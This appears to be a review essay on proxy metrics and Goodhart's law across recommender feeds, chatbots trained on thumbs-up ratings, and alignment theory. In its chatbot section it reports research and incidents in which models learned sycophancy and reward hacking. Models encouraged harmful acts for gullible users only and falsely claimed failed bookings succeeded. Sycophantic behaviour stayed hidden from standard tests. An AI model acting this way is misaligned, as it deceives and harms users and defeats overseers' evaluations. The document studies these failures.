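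A third team got a more encouraging result on Bluesky, a smaller network whose open design lets outsiders build complete feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes the experiment, led by William Brady and published in Nature. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 users received a feed ranked by predicted engagement, a chronological feed or a "diversified" feed that demoted toxic posts and people who post very often. The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterward. After the election, users of the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

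Enjoyment is a closer measure of welfare than opinion of the other party. But the engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, so it may poorly represent commercial systems that do raise engagement. The study is better evidence about a particular selection of posts than about a trade-off between engagement and enjoyment. Bluesky's users also lean left.

### Leaving social media and filtering it

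Some researchers have paid people to deactivate their accounts to test whether using a platform makes people better off. In one experiment, Hunt Allcott and colleagues found that leaving Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections improved well-being by 0.09 SD. Another experiment, before the 2020 election, found an improvement of about 0.06 SD in an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) cites both results, along with a study of Facebook's original spread across American colleges, which found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD.

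These effects are small, but revealed preference predicts the opposite sign, since people who choose to use Facebook should be worse off without it. The two-selves model makes the same prediction, but it omits habit and mistaken forecasts, which could explain the difference. People may also use Facebook for benefits that a mood questionnaire misses. In *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024), leaving Facebook reduced people's knowledge of general news. Another field experiment, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, found both effects. A user could reasonably accept a slightly lower mood in return for being better informed.

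Deactivating an account removes friends' messages, news and advertising along with the ranking, so deactivation experiments cannot show which of these causes the harm. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues let people keep using Facebook, X and Reddit but hid toxic posts and comments from some of them for six weeks. The filter hid anything that a classifier predicted at least a third of human raters would call toxic. Most critics of engagement ranking would expect hiding this content to help users.

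In an experiment with 664 participants, a filter that hid hostile social media posts made their mental health worse. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Symptoms were still elevated six weeks after the main intervention period. Hiding a similar amount of randomly chosen content had no such effect, so the disruption of the feed did not cause the harm. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, and the harm was greater for people who saw more posts from peers. It was also much greater among heavy users of Facebook and X than among users of Reddit, where people gather around topics more than personal ties. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues infer that people learned what their friends and political allies were arguing about even from hostile posts, and that the filter cut them off from this.

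An effect this large from a modest sample needs replication. It is bigger than the benefit of leaving Facebook entirely, and Stray and colleagues found no change in well-being in a much larger experiment that included a ranking designed to demote toxic posts. The two findings may be compatible, since a demoted post remains in the feed and a hidden one does not. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, which found that toxic content increases engagement. If that finding and the welfare result both hold, hiding toxic posts lowers both engagement and welfare, and engagement was the better proxy in this case.

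### Estimating value from behavior

A platform that stops maximizing engagement has to rank by something else. One option is to keep using behavior but work out how much each behavior reveals about value. Milli, Belli and Hardt did this in their study for Twitter, using notifications that recommended tweets. They represent value as a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values the notification and 0 otherwise. Instead of choosing weights for clicks and replies, they estimate

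Pr(V = 1 | behaviors)

and propose ranking by this probability. Since nobody observes V, the data alone cannot reveal it. The method needs one behavior, called the anchor, whose relation to value the designer is willing to assume. Twitter let users click "See less often" on a notification, and the researchers assumed that nobody does this to a notification they value. If A = 1 means that the user clicked it,

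Pr(V = 1 | A = 1) = 0

Let b be a particular combination of the other behaviors, such as a click followed by a reply. For each value a of the anchor, 0 or 1,

Pr(A = a, b) = Pr(A = a | b, V = 0) · Pr(b, V = 0) + Pr(A = a | b, V = 1) · Pr(b, V = 1)

Twitter's records supply the left side. If the two anchor rates on the right are known, we have two equations with two unknowns, and solving them gives the share of cases with behavior b that users valued.

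The method relies on three assumptions. Valued and unvalued notifications must have different anchor rates, or the equations have no unique solution. The anchor must not influence any other behavior in the model. A "See less often" click must also be equally informative about value whatever the user did beforehand. The designer also draws a diagram of which behaviors depend on which. In Twitter's case, the chance of clicking "See less often" depends on value and on whether the user saw the notification in the app's notifications tab, clicked it, or opened it, but not on whether the user replied.

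To get the anchor rates, the researchers assumed that half of the notifications the algorithm selected were valuable and that notifications Twitter had sent at random were worthless. They could then use the click rate on random notifications as the click rate on worthless ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users see a million notifications in the tab, of which 500,000 are worthless. Users click 10% of random notifications, so they should have clicked 50,000 of the worthless ones. They chose "See less often" on 1,000 of the notifications they clicked. All 1,000 must be worthless, so the anchor rate for worthless notifications that users clicked is 1,000 out of 50,000, or 2%. Now suppose that users replied to 10,000 notifications after clicking them, and chose "See less often" for 14 of these. At a rate of 2%, 14 anchor clicks imply 700 worthless notifications. The other 9,300 were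 valued, so a notification that gets a reply has a 93% probability of being valued.

If the designer instead assumed that 75% of all notifications were worthless, the estimate for replies would fall to 89.5%. Every behavior's probability of being worthless would rise by the same factor, so the behaviors would keep the same ranking, which is why the researchers could pick 50% without much justification.

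The diagram matters much more. In the first full version, the chance of choosing "See less often" did not depend on whether the user had clicked or opened the notification. But people often need to look at a tweet before they can reject it, so this version wrongly counted rejections that followed clicks as evidence that clicking indicates low value. The table gives the estimated probability of value after each behavior, compared with a starting probability of 0.5.

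| Behavior | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watch the video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Reply | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Favorite | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweet | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Stay more than 20 seconds | 0.296 | 0.991 |

In the corrected model, a long stay in the app was also strong evidence of value if a notification on the phone's home screen had brought the user there (0.906), but weaker evidence if the user was already in the app (0.641). Fixed weights would miss this difference.

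Milli, Belli and Hardt chose to judge the model by construct validity rather than engagement, because if value differs from engagement, a rise or fall in engagement would not show whether the model works. They listed five kinds of evidence that a designer should gather. For instance, the scores should predict users' survey answers, and interviews should confirm why people act as they do, since some favorite a tweet only to bookmark it or to end a conversation. They tested only whether the relations inside the model looked sensible, such as whether a favorite counted for more than a click. This is weak support, because they had revised the diagram after the first estimates looked wrong.

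The high figure for replies may be an overestimate, because such a test can miss worthless notifications. Suppose angry users vent by replying, and so choose "See less often" half as often as other people who got a worthless notification. In the invented example, the 14 anchor clicks would then represent 1,400 worthless notifications, and the true figure for replies would be 86%. The diagram assumes this does not happen. The anchor also misses content that people watch compulsively and never reject, which the model would count as valued.

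### Asking users, rating quality and bridging divides

Surveys avoid some of this guesswork, although YouTube has to predict most viewers' answers. Even a feed built from complete answers can have problems. Milli, Carroll and colleagues used participants' ratings to build a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranked feed, and it made readers happier. But it did this mostly by dropping tweets from the other party and attacks on the reader's own party. Attacks on the other party were about as common as in the ranked feed.

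The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so a platform with more material might find civil posts from the other party. They also tested a variant that broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of those without partisan hostility. The variant greatly reduced attacks on the other party without showing people more tweets from their own, but it required the researchers to add a goal that users had not stated.

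Quality signals replace the user's judgment with someone else's. Stray and colleagues tested a news ranking that drew on 95 outlets that outside experts rated as credible, and matched them to each user's interests. It reduced polarization by 0.044 SD, but it did not make people measurably better informed, and it lowered their ratings of their own experiences by 0.068 SD. Even an expert rating that is right about an outlet's accuracy can be a poor proxy for what a reader gains from another news story.

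Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. In one version, a language model predicted which political posts both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable and engaging. This ranking reduced time on X but had no statistically significant effect on polarization. Another version promoted posts with traits such as compassion and reasoning, and it had a significant effect only when it also demoted insults and outrage. Stray and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the versions with and without the demotion, so it is unclear how much the demotion contributed. Bridging also aims at a social goal, which it could achieve without making individual users better off. The predicted approval score is a proxy too, and publishers could learn to satisfy it.

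*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, by Uğurel and Yabe (2026), suggests that a system should sometimes recommend nothing. Under their rule, the system recommends an outing only if the probability that the trip is worth its cost exceeds a threshold. They have tested the rule only in simulation, where the programmer knows what each simulated traveler gains. A real platform would first have to estimate those gains.

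### Retention and the Netflix study

Platforms often answer their critics by arguing that they have to serve users well to retain them. A misleading headline may win a click, but people who keep getting misleading headlines will eventually leave. The argument is most plausible for subscription services, because each paid renewal gives people an occasion to reconsider. Some independent researchers accept part of the argument. One proposed recommender treats a user's later return as evidence of reflective value and ignores clicks during the visit.

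Retention corrects for some short-term mistakes, but it takes time to measure. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that users adjust to a new ranking over about three months, so a platform that tests a change for only two weeks could approve one that later drives people away. In the two-selves model, retention shows only that using a service is better than leaving it. The deactivation experiments cast doubt even on that, because people who had kept using Facebook felt slightly better on average without it. Twitter's ranked feed amplified anger even though platforms commonly test their rankings for retention.

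*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence from a company. Five of the six authors worked at Netflix and held a financial stake in it. The paper models the choices of two million American Netflix users among about 7,000 titles. In the model, a title's appeal depends on the user's viewing history and increases if Netflix recommends it. The model was checked against an experiment that randomly showed people more or less of certain categories. Its predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with the results.

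In the model's estimates, engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix returned to the kind of algorithm it used a decade earlier, by 12% if everyone saw the most popular titles, and by 16% if recommendations were random. The researchers also compared the chance of watching a title for users who were recommended it and average users who were not. Existing interest accounted for 51.3% of the difference, and the effect that a recommendation would have on anyone accounted for 6.8%. The remaining 41.9% came from targeting people on whom a recommendation had an unusually large effect.

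The targeting figure could come from a system that helps people find things they like, or from one that identifies the people least able to resist a compelling series. Zielnicki and colleagues call engagement and variety of viewing strong proxies for value to the firm, because both correlate with satisfaction and retention. They add that higher retention should also reflect greater consumer welfare, but how much depends on why people watch more, which their model does not identify. They therefore decline to make "precise claims about the user value of personalized recommendations".

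Part of the difficulty is that Netflix charges nothing extra for each title, so a choice to watch reveals little about how much the viewer values it. A purchase from a shop reveals more because the item has a price. Uğurel and Yabe cite a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues at the furniture retailer Wayfair, which found that personalized rankings produced substantial welfare gains compared with a list of bestsellers, though some customers gained much more than others. The experiment measured welfare as consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to the buyer and what it costs. Economists estimate that worth from what people choose to buy, so the result also depends on revealed preference, though that assumption is probably safer for buying a sofa than for watching another hour of video.

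## Chatbots trained on user approval

Chatbot companies have the same measurement problem as video services. They cannot see whether a conversation left someone better off, but they can record whether the user pressed thumbs-up or kept typing, and some of them train their models on these records. Critics say this encourages sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users when a candid answer would serve them better. The practice looks like engagement ranking in a new product to critics of recommender systems, and like training on a flawed reward to alignment researchers.

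### How ratings become a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every reply that a chatbot writes in training, which is far more than people can rate. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe one that Meta built for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. An annotator compares two replies to the same conversation x and prefers one, y₁, to the other, y₂. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and training minimizes the average of

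−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The function σ turns the gap between two scores into the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first reply. A gap of 0 means 50%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The chatbot then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

With thumbs-up data, users rate a single response instead of comparing responses. The label is 1 if the user pressed the button and 0 otherwise, though many users never press it. The model estimates Pr(thumbs-up | x, y), just as a feed's model estimates the probability of a click. A thumbs-up is more deliberate than a click, but it is the same kind of proxy. Users often give it before trying the advice, and they may never find out that an answer was false.

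The proxy is in one respect riskier for a chatbot than for a feed, because training can push a chatbot's replies in any direction that raises the score, while a feed can only choose among existing posts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

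OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more complicated explanation. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including changes to memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

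OpenAI did not publish the weights on the reward signals, but adding a signal can change which reply training favors, much as the weight on comments can change the order of posts in a feed. A flattering reply to a poor business plan may score lower than a candid one on the primary signal but higher on predicted approval. Once approval has enough weight, training favors the flattering reply, even if both signals are as accurate as before.

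Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users also tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the user test than to the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

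The trial with users was a weak check because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the new reward. Developers of the health-cost algorithm would have had the same problem if they had checked its predictions only against costs. Expert testing was the only check that did not depend on a metric. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on such qualitative evidence, even when the metrics look good.

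How much the ratings contributed is less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It did not report a version trained without the new signal, which would have separated the signal's effect from that of the other changes. Whatever the mix of causes, the episode fits the 2019 definition of outer misalignment, because the combined reward favored sycophancy even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged it.

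### Experiments with simulated users

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had tested, in four settings, what happens when user ratings are the main reward. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. A language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot to write more like the first group and less like the second. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

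| Setting | Situation | Behavior after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to do something harmful, such as drink or steal | Encourages it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user cannot see the error | Claims success, or discourages the booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leaves out the risks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agrees strongly, however extreme the opinion |

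These behaviors appeared within a few rounds, though the original model rarely showed most of them. They also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated therapy user rewarded encouragement. Since many real people would prefer honest advice, Williams and colleagues then split the users into two groups. Users whose profiles implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot still rewarded encouragement, while users described as independent rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the trained chatbot encouraged harmful behavior in that group and gave the rest appropriate advice.

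A simple calculation shows why a few gullible users are enough to reward a chatbot for treating them differently. Suppose independent users rate honest advice 8 and encouragement 2, while gullible users rate honest advice 4 and encouragement 9. If 2% of users are gullible, a chatbot that is honest with everyone averages 7.92, one that encourages everyone averages 2.14, and one that encourages only the gullible users averages 8.02. Selective encouragement scores highest however small the gullible group is, provided the chatbot can tell the two groups apart. If it could not, honesty would score much higher than encouragement.

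The training method may have strengthened the effect, because its positive examples came from the top-rated 6.25% of conversations. If the gullible users who received encouragement gave the highest ratings, that 2% of users could have supplied nearly a third of those examples. The targeting persisted even when the researchers removed the statement that these users were gullible, because other details in the profiles still distinguished them.

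After training with 2% gullible users, the chatbot scored about the same as the original model on published tests of sycophancy and toxicity, whose prompts do not contain the cues that set off the harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the test scores. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead talked users out of booking, for example by bringing up the weather at their destination.

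The users were simulated, and the researchers had instructed them to reward bad behavior. The experiments therefore cannot show how common such users are, or whether any commercial chatbot treats them differently. They do show that a chatbot can learn to single out a small group of users who reward harmful behavior, if the conversation contains clues about who belongs to that group. Paid annotators are a safer source of ratings in this respect, because the chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply.

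### What real users approve of

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at ratings from real users of Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. The study used a language model to flag conversations that might lead people to form false beliefs, or to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations, most often because Claude validated what the user already believed.

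In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. But each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. For each of 360 artificial prompts, they generated 32 replies and used the reward model to pick the best. Stronger selection had little effect on the rate of risky replies. This reward model was less biased than raw thumbs-up data, but it did not correct the problem.

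In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 leading models on Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behavior in 51% of cases. In the last of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot randomly assigned to endorse or criticize what they had done. Compared with the people it criticized, those it endorsed rated themselves 25% more in the right, were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, and rated their likelihood of returning to the chatbot 13% higher.

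In that situation, a developer who chose between the chatbots by either approval or expected use would pick the one that gave worse advice, at least if the community's view of such conflicts is a fair standard. But the study had no neutral chatbot, so it cannot show whether people were drawn to praise or put off by criticism.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found more support for the second explanation. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and compared these versions with the ordinary model. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing a different answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. About 400 people then discussed policy or worked on emails with one of the four versions. Participants rated the objective version as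 less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate either sycophantic version significantly above the ordinary one.

The ordinary model was already fairly sycophantic, which may be why extra flattery did not raise ratings. Ratings also did not differ clearly between the ordinary model and a version that gave up almost every correct answer under pressure. However, most of the participants' tasks had no single right answer, so participants had little chance to notice this behavior.

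If companies were increasingly training for approval, one might expect newer models to be more sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models on flattery and agreement and found no substantial trend toward more of either.

### Engagement as the stated goal

OpenAI treated the agreeable GPT-4o as a mistake, whereas Meta set out to increase engagement with its AI characters. Nie and colleagues aimed to raise both the "breadth" of engagement, which reflects how many people use the characters and how often, and its "depth", which is the amount of use among those people. Annotators' preferences supplied most of the reward. Meta also trained models to predict users' behavior, and used two of these predictions to choose training examples: whether the user would give a thumbs-up, and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues interpret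 continuing as a sign of "engaging and satisfactory content", which again relies on the revealed-preference assumption.

Between August 2024 and April 2025, Meta released eight new versions and tested each for a week against the one before. Seven increased engagement, by as much as 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. With version 12, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed, even though the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, well above the usual 50% to 65%. Training had exploited errors in the reward model, so the score rose but the behavior it was supposed to predict did not. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

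Version 12 failed by Meta's own standard, so it is a clear case of Goodhart's law and of outer misalignment under the 2019 definition. The other seven versions did what their makers intended, but that doesn't show they were good for users. Meta judged the models by engagement, safety and how well they followed instructions, and a one-week test would miss most effects on a user's life.

### Which research this work cites

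Williams and colleagues cite both recommender and alignment research. They note that recommender systems already learn from live or simulated users, and they expect similar commercial incentives to shape chatbots. Micah Carroll, one of that paper's two lead authors, also worked on the audit of Twitter's feed. Cheng and colleagues cite alignment papers on learning from human feedback and two studies of anger and hostility on social media. They conclude from the social media studies that companies should look beyond immediate satisfaction.

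Sharma and colleagues cite a good deal of alignment work, including Paul Christiano's 2019 scenario "you get what you measure", but no research on recommender systems. When they compare chatbots to social media, they cite a popular book on addictive technology.

### What approval data get right

Approval ratings also contain information about usefulness. OpenAI still describes them as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In the Claude data, ratings were well below average where people had acted on the chatbot's words in ways that did not fit their own values, often with signs of regret, so users do give lower ratings to bad advice once they recognize it. Some users also value affirmation for its own sake. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that about 10% of online discussions of ChatGPT's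 sycophancy were positive, and that some users described it as therapeutic.

While engagement rose, the rate at which Meta's characters followed instructions, one measure of their usefulness, increased from 59.2% to 84.8%. But Meta had paid annotators to test instruction following and rewrite replies that failed, so training on user approval probably accounts for only part of the increase.

Ratings are more informative when users can check the answer. A user can try a spreadsheet formula before rating it, but can't do the same with advice on whether to leave a partner. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction and proposes that companies offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being instead of approval of the next reply. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI similarly promised to give heavy weight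 to long-term satisfaction.

Such a mode would still need a metric. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) trains a chatbot on a mix of recorded behaviors chosen to reflect long-term welfare. It counts signs of therapeutic progress as well as continued use, so retention alone earns no reward, and it screens for reward hacking before release. These behaviors are also proxies, and the paper warns that the same method could just as easily maximize engagement.

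## Whether the three communities described the same problem

A critic of recommender systems and an alignment researcher can each recognize a familiar failure in the same chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings. The chatbot and the hospital software share a pattern in which a developer fits a system to P, somebody cares about T, and the two differ. This pattern is so broad that it also covers a bathroom scale that reads two pounds heavy, so the three communities would have to agree on more than that to have found the same problem in any useful sense.

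| | Fairness research | Critics of recommender systems | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the gap | Measurement error that differs by group | Users who act against their own judgment | An objective that omits things people value |
| Effect of stronger optimization | Seldom the main concern | Engagement rises, but users may end up worse off | Harm can grow without limit |
| Whose goal defines the target | The institution's stated purpose, or the people it judges | The user's | Usually the designer's or operator's |
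| Main remedy | A better label, or no prediction | Surveys and better models of users | Limits on optimization, and an objective that people keep revising |

### Where the gap comes from

In the hospital case, cost understated the illness of Black patients because hospitals spent less on them. In a feed, viewing time overstates the value of whatever people watch on impulse. For the alignment version, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, retell the older story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because the wish made no exception for food. Obermeyer made a similar point in Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*, saying that "algorithms are very literal".

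The three communities' accounts are easy to translate into one another. An alignment researcher could call cost an incomplete objective because it omits care that patients needed and never got, and could say the same of viewing time because it omits regret. But calling cost incomplete doesn't tell a designer what caused the racial bias or how to fix it, which is the information a designer most needs. If hospitals spent equally on equally sick patients, cost would still be an incomplete measure of health, but it would no longer rank Black patients too low. The bias came from unequal spending, and the hospital already had records of illness that could replace cost as the label.

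A platform has no direct record of what its users want. Kleinberg and colleagues compare it to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and cannot tell whether the guests want a refill or want the bowl taken away. Someone also has to decide whether the guests' later regret counts for more than their earlier craving. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, by contrast, the designer's preferences are consistent, but there are too many of them to write down.

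The three communities described problems that share a form but have different causes, and the cause determines what data would help. In this respect, the problems are related but not the same.

### What stronger optimization does

Alignment researchers have studied this question in much more mathematical detail than the other two communities. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four ways this can happen.

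In regressional Goodhart, P equals T plus random noise, so selecting for high P also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. If T and the noise are both normally distributed with mean 0 and the same spread, a case with a P of 4 has an expected T of only 2. This gap is unavoidable but fairly benign, since expected T still rises with P and a designer who knows how noisy P is can correct for it.

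In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between proxy and target holds over the ordinary range and fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. Meta's version 12 may be another case, since it earned unusually high scores from the reward model while depth of engagement fell.

Causal Goodhart occurs when P and T are correlated but acting on P does not change T. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which more informative answers tend to be longer. A reward model may learn to favor length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

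Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims, such as the political parties that attacked opponents more harshly once Facebook rewarded comments.

The racial bias in the hospital software fits none of these four, because optimization did not cause it. Spending already understated how ill Black patients were before anyone ranked patients by cost.

A worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose an agency ranks applicants by a measure P of their need T, and that T is spread evenly from 0 to 10 in each of two equally large groups, A and B. Write

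P = T + error

and consider two kinds of error. In the first, the error is 0 for everyone in group A and −1 for everyone in group B. In the second, group makes no difference, but the error X has a heavy tail, which means that very large values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. It is always at least 1, and for any x above 1,

Pr(X > x) = 1/x³

One applicant in eight therefore has an error above 2, and one in a thousand has an error above 10. The table shows what happens as the agency admits fewer people.

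| Share admitted | Average need, constant shift | Group B's share of places, constant shift | Average need, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 7.7 | 44% | 7.7 |
| 15% | 9.2 | 33% | 9.1 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 0% | 9.2 |
| 0.5% | 9.95 | 0% | 8.1 |
| 0.05% | 9.995 | 0% | 6.8 |

With the constant shift, applicants from group B must be a full point needier than applicants from group A to get in, wherever the agency sets the cutoff. Tighter selection makes this worse for group B as a whole, until it gets no places. Yet the average need of the people admitted stays close to what a perfect measure would achieve (9.5 rather than 9.75 when 5% are admitted). An agency that watched only this average would conclude that its ranking worked well, and that it worked better when the agency was more selective.

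With the heavy-tailed error, P and T have a correlation of 0.96 across all applicants, and selection works well until the cutoff is so high that the agency admits only about 8% of them. Beyond that point, the average need of those admitted falls. An applicant must have an enormous error to clear a very high cutoff, and enormous errors are as common among the least needy as among the neediest. As the cutoff rises further, the average approaches 5, the same as a lottery would give.

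El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved several results of this kind in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). If T is evenly spread and the error follows a power law, as here, P and T become negatively correlated among the cases with the highest P. If T and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation only shrinks toward zero, and extremely slowly. Their rough guide for errors with thick tails is that a designer can safely select the top 14%, but no fewer, when the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

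Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reached a similar conclusion about the average value of what gets selected. If the tail of the error is sufficiently heavier than the tail of the true value, extreme selection is no better than no selection. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, selection keeps helping indefinitely. They also examined two reward models for chatbots, whose scores looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too.

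These results assume that the error is independent of T, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case without that assumption, in which the errors have the thickest tails where T is lowest, so selecting for P drives the average T down without limit.

It is hard to say whether the errors in real feeds are heavy-tailed. Facebook's scores for posts were, but the errors in those scores may not have been, since a few posts may really be worth far more than the rest. Heavy-tailed errors would do the most damage when a system picks a handful of items from a very large number, as a feed does.

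Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a proxy can fail under optimization even without random error, if it omits something people value. Their example is a recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of these four amounts, and because attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. The system maximizes only revenue plus engagement quality.

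Suppose, with invented starting values, that revenue and engagement quality begin at 1 each and the other two amounts at 7 each, for a total of 16. The total rises at first, because the system takes from what is plentiful and adds to what is scarce. It reaches 20 when all four amounts are at 5. The system keeps going because its objective is still rising. If no amount can fall below zero, it stops when revenue and engagement quality are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

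The general theorem describes the world by a list s of L attributes. U(s) is the value of the world to the designer, and a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Both functions are continuous and increase with every attribute, so the designer always wants more of each, but more of each uses up resources. The main condition is that for every number u, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, if anyone pushes the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, when each further gain in an attribute adds less value or costs more of the others, under some technical conditions. Now give the system any fixed objective that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that for every u, however low, full optimization eventually brings U down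 to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to existing systems. The optimizer must push the proxy to its maximum, nobody may revise the objective, and something the proxy omits must be able to get very bad. Care management software does not meaningfully meet either of the first two conditions, because it only predicts costs, and a hospital with a fixed number of places acts on the predictions. A feed comes closer, though companies do change the weights in its objective. The theorem best describes a system with broad power over the world and an objective that nobody can correct, which is the case that worries alignment researchers most.

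The accounts differ substantially on the effect of optimization. Alignment researchers describe a harm that may not exist until a system optimizes hard. The harm in the hospital was present at every cutoff. Feeds fall in between because, in the two-selves model, more engagement can help users at first and hurt them later.

### Whose goal defines the target

One can accept all of Obermeyer and colleagues' findings and still deny that the hospital software was misaligned. Hospitals and insurers run care management programs partly to save money. If they bought the software to find expensive patients, it worked as intended, and Black patients suffered because it was aligned with the buyers when it should have been aligned with the patients.

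The reply is that buyers were supposed to get predictions of complex health needs, so that a program could manage them. Obermeyer and colleagues give this as the algorithm's stated goal, and in the Healthcare Innovation interview Obermeyer likewise described cost as a way of measuring need. Total cost was also a poor target even for a buyer who wanted to save money. The manufacturer helped test a different label, which would be odd if it had wanted to predict cost for its own sake.

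This reply works for a hospital that wanted to help its sickest patients, but not for every possible buyer. If an insurer wanted only a list of expensive patients, the objection is correct. Stating a purpose is easy, and Optum defended its product by pointing to how well it predicted cost.

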